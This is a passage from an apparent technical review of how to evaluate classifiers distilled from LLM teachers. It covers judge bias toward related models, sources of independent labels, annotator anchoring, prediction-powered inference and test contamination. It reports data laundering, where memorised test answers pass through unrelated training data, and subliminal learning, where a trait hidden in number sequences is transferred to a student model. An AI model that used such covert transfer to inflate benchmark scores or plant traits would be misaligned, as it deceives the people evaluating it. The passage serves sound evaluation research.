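The main experiment tested the first relationship. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, because that training might have included another model's output. Each pair of student models then answered the questions in two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805), and the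 models that had written the training data judged which answers were better.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, two of the Mistral students had these results:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student won | Gemini's student won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student. To measure the bias, let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that model i's student wins when model j judges. The *preference leakage score* is

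PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

where AVG(i, j) is the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). For GPT-4o's student, the average win rate is 45.95%, and 55.1% is 19.9% above it. For Gemini's student, the average is 54.05%, and 63.2% is 16.9% above it. The score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, as here, the score is close to the plain gap between the judges, 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points.

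Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores were:

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in every pair that includes Gemini and close to zero in the pair without it. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 questions, their verdicts also suggested that Gemini favoured its own student most and Llama favoured its own least.

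The near-zero scores do not show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges, because the score compares two judges only with each other. A preference they share cancels out, just as an error goes unnoticed when two labellers both make it. The score alone also cannot distinguish favouritism from a real difference in what the judges value.

Li and colleagues tested the other relationships on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

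| Relationship between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a Mistral model trained on a judge's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. The bias was almost as strong after this extra step. Many developers keep their training data secret, so a team may not know that two models are related.

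The bias also grew steadily with the share of the generator's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. It fell to 5.2% when the students learned from the generator's choices between two answers instead of copying its answers. Much of the bias seems to come from presentation. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges recognised their own students' writing no better than chance, so asking a judge whether it recognises the writing would not reveal the bias.

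Telling GPT-4 to be impartial did not reduce its bias towards related student models. On comparisons that people had already judged, its errors in favour of those models exceeded its errors against them by 17.8 points. The gap was 18.3 points with a warning in the prompt and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned first. Correcting its verdicts with a bias estimated from similar examples cut the gap to 7.3.

There is much less evidence from public leaderboards. AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, where people vote. Li and colleagues treat the Vicuna models as students of GPT-4, but three models are too few to rule out other explanations.

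Later studies support parts of the finding without repeating the experiment. Kim and colleagues found that some judges considerably overrated models from their own company, even on multiple-choice questions, where style can't matter. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* takes the problem as established and uses different judges for training and evaluation, but notes that these judges may have learned from overlapping data before its experiment. The generators in the original experiment all date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

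For a plain classifier, preference leakage is probably a smaller worry than shared errors, because a bare label has no style for the teacher to prefer. The bias was also weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming. Preference leakage becomes a bigger worry if the team's student also explains its decisions and the teacher grades the explanations.

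### When agreement is the right measure

When a developer already accepts the teacher's decisions and only wants them at a lower price, agreement with the teacher measures what the developer needs. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (Wu, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a project at PayPal. The teacher sorts requests into 60 task categories but must compare each request with every category in turn, while the student answers in a single pass. The team wanted to preserve the teacher's behaviour, so their main measure was agreement with the teacher. The deployed student reached 76.5% agreement on 200 examples.

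Wu and colleagues state that this "measures imitation, not correctness", and one of their tests shows the difference. On 300 hand-written requests, the student gave the teacher's label 39% of the time and the human label 19% of the time. They attribute the low agreement mainly to phrasing unlike the training data. The 20-point gap is the share of requests where both models gave the same wrong label minus the share where only the student was right. Both models therefore gave the same wrong label to at least 60 of the 300 requests.

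Agreement is also useful during development. A low score on the validation set shows that the student has not yet learned to label as the teacher does, whether or not the teacher is right. Running the teacher twice on the same items gives a sensible target. If the teacher repeats its label on 96% of them, a student with 95% agreement has little left to learn from it.

If the team knows how accurate the teacher is on the same kind of text, it can use agreement to estimate a range for the student's accuracy. The student's accuracy can differ from the teacher's by at most the share of items on which they disagree. If a sample of human labels showed that the teacher was 90% accurate, and the student agreed with it 99% of the time, the student's accuracy would be between 89% and 91%, apart from sampling error. At the team's 94% agreement, the range would be 84% to 96%.

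## Where can independent test labels come from?

To pin down the student's accuracy more closely than teacher agreement allows, the team needs labels that the teacher did not write.

| Source of labels | Main expense | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New human labels | Annotators' time | Annotators may see a model's answer or ask a model themselves |
| An existing benchmark | Matching its categories to the task | The categories may mean something slightly different |
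| Texts whose label follows from how someone made them | Writing or finding the texts | They cover only the cases their makers thought of |

### Paying people to label the test set

A test set is much smaller than a training set, so developers can often afford human labels for the test set alone. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing Before Saying*, where they trained probes to predict whether a language model would solve a maths problem before the model began its answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled Llama 3.1 8B's answers in the training set as right or wrong. Master's students in science and engineering, paid 16 euros an hour, judged each answer in the test sets against a reference solution.

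On test sets of 1,000 items, the students and GPT-4o mini gave the same label on 90.9% of algebra questions, 93.4% of olympiad problems and 94.8% of Chinese school exercises. The 5 to 9% disagreement is about as large as the effects in the study. Scored on the human labels, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 2.9 to 7.3 points.

GPT-4o mini labelled the test items as well as the training items for a second model, Mistral 7B, and the probes beat the text classifier by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Random labelling errors would tend to shrink such a lead, but errors that follow a pattern could create one if the probes learned the pattern better than the text classifier did. Afzal and colleagues therefore advise caution with the Mistral results.

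Kostelník, Hradiš and Dočekal (2026) planned the same division of labour from the start in *CzechTopic*. The task is to mark the words in an old Czech text that express a given topic, such as labour disputes. One annotator read a group of five similar texts and defined two to five topics. Other annotators then marked where each topic occurred, without seeing anyone else's marks. The resulting test set has 525 texts and 1,820 text-topic pairs.

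For development, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini labelled 187,773 pairs using a similar procedure. Kostelník and colleagues divided these into training and validation sets by group, so no text or topic was in both. A person took 15 to 25 minutes to mark one group of five texts. At that rate, one pass over the test set takes about 35 hours, and one over the development set would take about 3,600 hours.

They scored the teacher and the students against people, and also scored the people against one another:

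| | Is the topic present? (F1) | Which words express it? (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with one another | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| gpt-5-mini, the teacher | 67.8 | 53.4 |
| RobeCzech, the best student | 72.1 | 48.3 |

The student did better than its teacher at noticing a topic, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. It did worse at marking the exact words. The human row shows how well people agree with one another, which is a more realistic target than a perfect score of 100. The student's score of 72.1 is about 11 points below that target.

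### Borrowing a benchmark

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) took its test labels from existing benchmarks. The goal was to build a filter for harmful requests that runs on an ordinary processor. The teacher was Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model from Meta that judges whether a prompt breaks safety rules. In about eight hours, it labelled roughly 97,000 prompts from 19 public datasets as either safe or in one of seven categories of harm, such as self-harm and hate speech.

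The gold set has 6,361 prompts in four slices:

| Slice | Source | Prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Three safety benchmarks | 1,585 | Choosing between models |
| Headline | AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons | 1,176 | Main score |
| Stress | *ALERT* (2024), a collection of attack prompts | 3,000 | Hostile wording |
| Harmless | Prompts reserved from the training sources | 600 | False alarms |

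The teacher wrote none of these labels. For the first three slices, da Cruz Filho and colleagues mapped each benchmark's categories to their own seven categories.

To keep the texts apart, they standardised the form of each prompt and computed a hash of the result. When a prompt was in both the training data and the gold set, they deleted it from the training data. Deleting it from the gold set instead would have changed the benchmark, and by a different amount for every training set. This check finds only prompts that are identical after standardising. A search for near-duplicates was an optional second step.

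Macro-F1 below is the average of the F1 scores for the seven categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Headline macro-F1 | Stress macro-F1 | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM (student) | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% |
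| Word-frequency classifier (student) | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |

The teacher leads on the headline slice. DistilBERT scores higher on the stress slice, but the confidence intervals overlap, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude only that it matches the teacher there.

Regardless of category, the teacher blocked 73.6% of the harmful prompts, the Qwen student 70.8% and DistilBERT 77.1%. The teacher missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts, and a test that used its labels would have counted those prompts as harmless.

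### How independent is the borrowed benchmark?

The gold labels are independent of the teacher's labels, but the benchmark still influenced the system. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues state that they never ran a teacher on the benchmark. However, they chose Llama Guard 3 8B because it scored best on the gold benchmark, and choosing a model on test data biases its score upward. The effect is probably small, since the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard scored within about 0.01 of the larger one on both the headline and the stress slice.

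The development slice was also used to select models, so 4,776 prompts remain for an independent test. The blocking rates of 70.8% to 77.1% include the development prompts.

The source of the harmless prompts matters more, because they support the claim that the Qwen student raises fewer false alarms than its teacher. All 600 come from datasets that also supplied training prompts, so the test measures false alarms on kinds of text the students had already seen. The student's advantage is also small, with 23 false alarms against the teacher's 29 and overlapping intervals. Familiar sources did not guarantee a good result, since the word-frequency classifier still raised false alarms on 25.2% of the prompts. Still, a fairer comparison would use harmless prompts from a collection absent from training, such as XSTest, a public set built to expose exaggerated caution.

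The mapping between categories is the least certain part. ALERT alone has 32 narrow categories, each of which had to be matched to one of the seven. Of the original 6,802 gold rows, 441 fit none of the seven and were dropped. For the rest, nobody measured whether a person reading the prompt would choose the category it was mapped to.

A translation error in the gold labels can change how models rank, because a model that makes the matching mistake is scored as correct. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue instead that such an error would affect all models alike and leave their order unchanged. But the teacher's categories also went through a translation table before the students learned from them, so the students could pick up the same misplacement as the gold labels.

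Harmful advice may be an example. The teacher's F1 for this category is 0.42 on the headline slice, where AILuminate has a closely corresponding category, but about 0.20 over the whole benchmark. The paper attributes the low scores to a badly defined category, because every model does poorly on it. Incorrectly mapping the other benchmarks' categories onto these seven would produce much the same pattern. Asking people to sort a few hundred randomly chosen gold prompts into the seven categories would help distinguish these explanations.

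### Labels fixed by construction

The benchmarks used for the three harmful slices contain only harmful prompts, so the harmful-or-harmless label needed no translation and only the category was uncertain.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used the same kind of knowledge to repair training labels. One dataset consisted of synthetic personal information, which the teacher often failed to flag, so they added that category to all 1,711 rows. Two other datasets contained only harmful requests, but the teacher labeled about 240 of them safe. They recovered around 150 of these with a second model and the datasets' own labels, and dropped the other 90.

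The team could build a test like this for its medical classifier. A pharmacist could add a sentence of dosage advice to each of 200 ordinary news passages, and write another 200 passages that mention a dose without giving advice, like the inquest report. The labels would be known in advance, and the second group would show whether the student flags every mention of a dose. Facts that a program can check can also provide independent labels, as when Badanin compared chess descriptions with the board.

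A constructed test needs examples of both classes. A classifier that blocked everything would catch every prompt in the three harmful slices, and its mistakes would show up only on the 600 harmless prompts. Constructed cases can also be easier or harder than natural ones, so a score on the pharmacist's passages would show whether the student has a particular fault, but not how often it would be right on next month's news.

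### When annotators see the teacher's answer

*Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is a problem when annotators create gold labels by correcting the teacher's labels, though this method seems inexpensive.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how seeing a model's suggestions affects human labels, in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main task was to choose which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 quotes from conversations about Covid in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. When other annotators saw GPT-4's choices first, they chose 81 to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions.

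Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's answers were the same both times. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 without suggestions to 19 with them, and the suggestions did not save time.

Choosing themes is a matter of judgement, so some annotators may have been right to follow GPT-4. Their labels would then be better but still not independent, and a student model trained on GPT-4's labels would still score higher for sharing its tendencies. Experts may be less likely to follow GPT-4, but the experiment did not include any.

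Tasks with a definite answer have a related problem. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors of known kinds:

| Planted error | Share that annotators caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or type of emission | about 77% |
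| Figure that broke the labelling rules | 31% |

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Every annotator saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of anchoring from the difficulty of the rules. The errors that reviewers caught least often were misunderstandings of the rules. The teacher makes this kind of error when it treats every dose as advice.

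Annotators can record their own answer before they see the model's, as they did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual study of what a text reveals about its speaker. An expert then reviewed a set of cases chosen mainly for disagreement and settled the reference labels. The expert found real omissions by the annotators, but this kind of review can bias a score. With yes-or-no labels, changing a human label that differs from the model's makes the two match. Reviewing only disagreements can therefore only raise the model's score, while errors shared by the annotator and the model remain. The expert should also review some cases where the two agreed, without knowing which cases those are.

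Some gold sets are only partly independent because a model helped select the items that people reviewed. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents*, Macalaba, Solatorio and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find references to datasets in reports on refugees and conflict. They tested it on 1,706 passages that they call manually annotated, and no document appeared in both the training and test sets. But they also describe a procedure in which software picked out candidates, a language model judged them, and people settled the labels. If the annotators saw only those candidates, any reference that the software missed would be absent from the gold set, and the trained model would not be penalized for missing it too. Its reported recall of 70.5% would then be too high.

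### When annotators ask a model themselves

Annotators may also consult a language model without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site, admitted using them for open-ended questions. Turning off copy and paste, showing the text as an image and giving explicit instructions reduce the practice but do not end it.

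These figures are for writing, and clicking a label takes less effort, so the rate for labelling may be lower. To see what it could do to a score, suppose annotators copy a share q of the gold labels from the teacher itself, regardless of how hard the items are. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × true accuracy + q × teacher agreement

If a student model is 87% accurate and agrees with its teacher 94% of the time, its measured accuracy rises to 89.3% when annotators copy a third of the test labels from the teacher. Copying from a different model would have a smaller effect, but would still raise measured accuracy because models share many of their errors. A majority vote does not help much if several annotators used the same model.

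### Combining a few human labels with many teacher labels

Suppose the team has teacher labels for 10,000 held-out documents, and the student agrees with 95% of them. People have labelled another 500 documents drawn at random from the same pool. On those 500, the student agrees with the teacher on 94% and with the people on 87%.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a way to use both sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Let A be 1 if the student gives the teacher's label for a document and 0 if not, and let H be 1 if the student gives the human label. With N documents that have only teacher labels and n that have both,

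estimated accuracy = (1/N) Σ Aⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Hᵢ − Aᵢ)

The first term is teacher agreement on the large set. The second is a correction, measured on the small set, for how far agreement overstates accuracy:

0.95 + (0.87 − 0.94) = 0.88

The estimate is one point above the 87% from the human labels alone, because the 500 documents happened to have slightly lower teacher agreement than the rest.

Teacher labels alone would give a wrong estimate of 95%, with a margin of error of only 0.4 points. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, confidence intervals computed by treating a model's predictions as the truth missed the true value.

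The margin of error for PPI depends on how often people agree with the student on the 30 human-labelled documents where it differs from the teacher. If they agree with the student on 5, the 95% margin is 2.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the 500 human labels alone. Getting the same reduction without the teacher would take about 150 more human labels. If they agree with the student on all 30, agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to accuracy, and the margin grows to 3.8 points, which is wider than with the human labels alone.

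A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the teacher's labels a weight λ:

estimated accuracy = (λ/N) Σ Aⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Hᵢ − λAᵢ)

The formula uses only human labels at λ = 0 and is the same as the original formula at λ = 1. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) explains how to choose λ from the data so that, in large samples, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. In the example with 5 documents, λ is about 0.7, and the estimate is 87.7% with a margin of 2.5 points.

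The method rests on several assumptions:

- Both sets are random samples from the same population. The gold prompts in the safety benchmark would not qualify, because they come from different collections than the teacher-labelled ones.
- Nobody chose which documents to label by looking at the models' answers. A set of disagreements would give the wrong correction.
- The team fixed the student and the teacher's prompt without using either set.
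- The human labels are right. If annotators had seen the teacher's answers, H and A would be more alike, and the correction would be too small.
- The documents are independent of one another.

### Computing the interval when rows share a document

The last assumption fails when the rows are passages, since passages from one article tend to go wrong together. Broska and Howes keep the estimate but change its margin. With n and N now counting passages, the steps are:

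1. For each article g, take the passages with human labels and add up H minus the estimated accuracy. Call the sum ε_g.
2. For every passage in the article, take A minus its overall average. Multiply by 1 if the passage has a human label and by −n/N if it does not, then add these up. Call the sum Z_g.
3. Compute the standard error from the article sums:

standard error = (1/n) √( Σ (ε_g − λZ_g)² )

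The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error calculation sums the errors within each article before squaring, so an article whose passages are all wrong widens the interval far more than the same number of errors spread over many articles.

Broska and Howes tested the method on 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese news broadcasts. Each frame had two labels for whether the prime minister was on screen, one from a person and one from a face-recognition program. They repeatedly hid some of the human labels and estimated the prime minister's share of screen time. Intervals that treated frames as independent contained the true share in only 25 to 54% of runs, instead of the intended 95%. The method's intervals contained it in 93 to 95% of runs, except in the setting with the fewest labelled broadcasts, where they did so in 88%. The method therefore needs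 a reasonable number of documents with human labels.

Resampling, which Bayizere's software uses, is an alternative that needs no variance formula. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes the basic version for PPI, which resamples both sets and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates. For grouped rows, *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) draws whole groups instead of single rows. This requires people to label all of a group or none of it, while the method of Broska and Howes also accepts partly labelled groups.

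When labels are scarce, labelling part of every group works better than labelling a few groups completely. When 5% of the frames had human labels, concentrating those labels in a few fully labelled broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with spreading them over all broadcasts. If the team can get 500 human labels for its 8,000 held-out passages, it should therefore label one or two passages from each of the 400 articles rather than every passage from 25 of them.

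## What if the labelling model has already seen the test set?

Gold labels that the team has only just paid for can't have been in the teacher's training data, but published ones can. Suppose the team also tests its classifier on a public benchmark of 1,000 news passages that doctors labelled in 2023, and the company behind the teacher had collected those passages and labels from the web as training data. None of the team's training articles are in the benchmark, so a search for overlap finds nothing. The student may still score higher than it would have with a teacher that hadn't been trained on the benchmark.

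A labelling model, or teacher, that has already seen the test set can affect the evaluation in three ways. If it writes training texts, it may repeat test items in them. If it labels real texts, it may do better on those it has already seen. It may also pass on information about the test set through output that seems unrelated to it.

### Repeated test items

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, showed how readily models repeat their training data. They gave OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public, only the markers that open a user's turn, so it made up both a request and an answer. They then looked for the closest match to each output among 939,000 examples from one stage of its training.

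Almost none of 100,000 outputs counted as repetition under the usual test, which requires about 90% of the characters to match. Barbero and colleagues found far more repetition when they compared meanings, using a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. They estimate that matching characters misses at least nine tenths of the repetition. In one case, OLMo 2 repeated an arithmetic question and its answer but changed the four wrong options. The similarity was 0.70 by characters and 0.99 by meaning.

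A smaller OLMo 2 model trained on about 930,000 such outputs did about as well on most of eight benchmarks as a model trained on the original examples. Training on a model's output is therefore partly training on that model's training data, including any test questions it contains.

The prompt in this experiment is unusually good at getting a model to reproduce its training data, and it works only on open models. A request for short news passages would probably produce fewer copies. A team that generates its training texts should still check them against the test set, as Yousefiramandi and Cooney did with their patents.

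### Familiar documents

A teacher that only labels can't copy a test passage into the training set, but it can have memorized published labels. Many public datasets have training and test parts that are both online with their labels. Suppose a team has the teacher relabel the training part, trains a student on those labels, and tests it on the test part. If the teacher has memorized many of the published labels, it might label 96% of these documents correctly, compared with 88% of new ones. The student then learns from better labels than the team would get for a new collection. Its test score may be accurate for this student, but it overestimates how well the same method will work on the next project.

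If the teacher has already seen the benchmark, testing it there also inflates the estimate of its accuracy, and therefore the estimated range for the student's accuracy. Suppose the student agrees with the teacher 94% of the time. A team that measured the teacher on the familiar benchmark would put the student's accuracy between 90% and 100%, but on new documents the range is 82% to 94%. The team could avoid this mistake by measuring the teacher against human labels for a sample of its own articles.

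The effect of exposure on a score is hard to measure, because the items a model has seen may also be easier. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by controlling which items each model sees. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values. The right value depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task, so guessing scores 25%. For each model and programming language, he fine-tuned one copy on the facts for half the tasks and another on the facts for the rest. Every task therefore has one score from a copy that had seen its fact 64 times and one from a copy that had never seen it.

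| Model and language | Gain on the exact task | Gain on a reworded task | Gain with the data or functions restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 points | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Rewording made almost no difference to Singh's models, but it wiped out the gains of the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues had trained on copies of MATH problems. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A MATH problem requires a long written solution, and a model that has only memorised the words can easily go wrong partway through. Singh's models had to recall one value attached to a name, and rewording left the name unchanged. A category label is more like that value than like a worked solution, so rewording the benchmark's passages might not stop the labelling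 model from recalling their labels.

The size of these gains depends on Singh's settings, and few benchmark items will appear 64 times in a short burst of a frontier model's training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the effect of test copies faded when they trained on more fresh text. A benchmark that appeared once or twice among the trillions of words in the teacher's training data may have had little effect, but a popular one may have appeared on many websites.

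### Data laundering

The first demonstration that knowledge of a test can pass through unrelated training data came from Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*. They used the 198 hardest questions of GPQA, a multiple-choice science test at graduate level with four options per question. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a teacher on the test questions and answers until it scored 95.5%. The teacher was a two-layer version of BERT, a small language model from 2018.
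2. The teacher scored the four options of each of 20,000 questions from MedMCQA, a separate set of medical questions.
3. They trained a second two-layer BERT to reproduce those scores.
4. They tested this student on GPQA.

The student, a two-layer BERT, scored 73.9%, averaged over three runs. The same kind of model scored 25.8%, no better than guessing, when it learned from the published answers to the medical questions. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 77.3%. A two-layer BERT can't answer graduate-level science questions, so the teacher's memorization of the test must account for nearly all of the gain.

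The training objective mixed two sources:

L = (1 − α) L_hard + α L_soft

L_hard measures the student's error against the published answers to the medical questions, and L_soft measures how far the student's scores are from the teacher's. With α = 0, L_soft had no weight in training, and the student got 25.8% on GPQA. With α = 0.1 it got 48.5%, and with α = 1 it got 74.7% in a single run.

The content of the medical questions mattered surprisingly little. When Mansurov and colleagues replaced every question and option with random characters, the student still reached 49.0%, so nobody could have found the leak by reading the training texts. The score fell to 28.7% only when all the questions, and all the options, consisted of the same letter repeated.

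The team's student sees only labels, whereas the student in *Data Laundering* received the teacher's four scores for each question. Scores of 2.1, 1.9, −0.3 and −4.0 show that the teacher rated the second option almost as high as the first and the fourth far lower, while the label "A" shows neither. With thousands of such scores, a student can copy much of how the teacher computes its answers, including parts the teacher uses for the test. Ordinary labelling does not expose these scores. *Data Laundering* also didn't test the teacher's labels alone, since the labels in L_hard were the published answers.

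Other models inherited less. A two-layer GPT-2 scored 43.0% and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 39.4%, although their teachers scored 100%. There is no score for Llama models trained with a clean teacher, so some of the 39.4% may come from the model's own ability.

### Learning from the teacher's text

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues tested what happens when students see only the teacher's text. They trained a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher on GPQA. Each teacher then wrote 3,000 training examples of number sequences and 3,000 of answers to general questions. Each had two students, one its own size and one smaller.

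A second experiment applied the same procedure to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A student's gain on GPQA would be contamination, because the GPQA teachers had seen the test questions. The ARC teachers had seen only the training questions, so a gain on ARC would be knowledge or skill that carries over to new questions.

| Training data | GPQA, average of four students | ARC, average of four students |
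|---|---|---|
| None (the original models) | 26.3% | 72.7% |
| Number sequences | 29.4% | 75.1% |
| Ordinary responses | 31.1% | 75.9% |

A rise of 3 points on GPQA is about six questions. To see whether the teacher's exposure had caused it, Mansurov and colleagues trained the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, on text from a clean teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. Converted from percentages, its results on the 198 GPQA questions were:

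| Training data | Before training | Clean teacher | Teacher trained on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 52 right | 56 | 59 |
| Ordinary responses | 52 right | 52 | 62 |

With number sequences, the clean teacher produced 2.0 of the 3.5 points, leaving a difference of three questions. When two models are close to guessing, chance alone typically separates their scores by about nine questions out of 198. The gap of three is therefore no evidence of contamination, and the gap of ten for ordinary responses is weak evidence. All four students improved with both kinds of text, which strengthens the case for contamination, but only one had a clean-teacher control, and most of the results come from a single training run.

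The ARC result is stronger. Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.3% when trained on number sequences from the ARC-trained teacher and 47.4% when trained on sequences from the clean one, a gap of about 104 questions out of 1,172. This gap isn't a sign of cheating, because the teacher hadn't seen those questions. Only the Qwen students improved. Training on ARC hadn't improved the Gemma teacher, which scored 89.4% before and 88.6% afterwards, so it had no improvement to pass on.

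Students trained only on text gained a much smaller share of their teacher's advantage than the BERT student in *Data Laundering*, which gained about 69%. Training on GPQA raised the two teachers' scores by 32 and 35 points, and their same-size students gained 2 to 7 points, or 6 to 19% of the teachers' gain.

### Subliminal learning

The idea of using number sequences came from research on *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025. In their main experiment, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists begins to name the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred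 when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

Skills can pass in the same way, and they are closer to benchmark knowledge. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they limited which parts of the two models could change. A control student, trained on answers from the original model, scored 26.6%.

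A harder skill, predicting the output of a random mathematical function, transferred only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next words. A student trained on text alone learned to answer with four numbers, as the task required, but the numbers were useless. Some gains on a benchmark could likewise come from a better way of answering rather than knowledge of the answers.

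The effect has several partly competing explanations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises one that attributes it to *divergence tokens*, the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Leaving those places out of training mostly removes the effect.

Blank and colleagues explain how the student changes. An instruction such as "you love owls" shifts the model's internal state h in a roughly constant direction:

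v_teacher = average over prompts x of [h(owl instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

This shift slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student with the same internals can best imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it a preference for owls. Undoing the learned shift removed more than half of that preference. The same direction means something else in another model, so imitating the numbers doesn't teach that model to like owls. Consistent with this, shifting OLMo in its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

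The effect also depends heavily on the prompt and the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the same opening instructions as in training and in 12.9% without them. The original model named it in 8.9%. The effect weakened when the add-on was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

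Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when adjusting a whole model, though a small one, so LoRA isn't essential. A shared base model isn't strictly essential either. They trained many students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student:

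| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

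Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences generated by a Qwen model that had been instructed to love cats. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none. But when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities, students built on the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage.

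### When teacher and student are unrelated

The team's teacher is a frontier model, and its student might be DistilBERT, which has a different developer and architecture. The student trains on articles that people wrote, and the teacher supplies only yes-or-no labels. None of the conditions that made hidden transfer strong are present, so hidden transfer is probably negligible for the team. This is an inference, because none of these experiments trained a student on bare category labels from a frontier model.

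Three choices would make the risk more serious:

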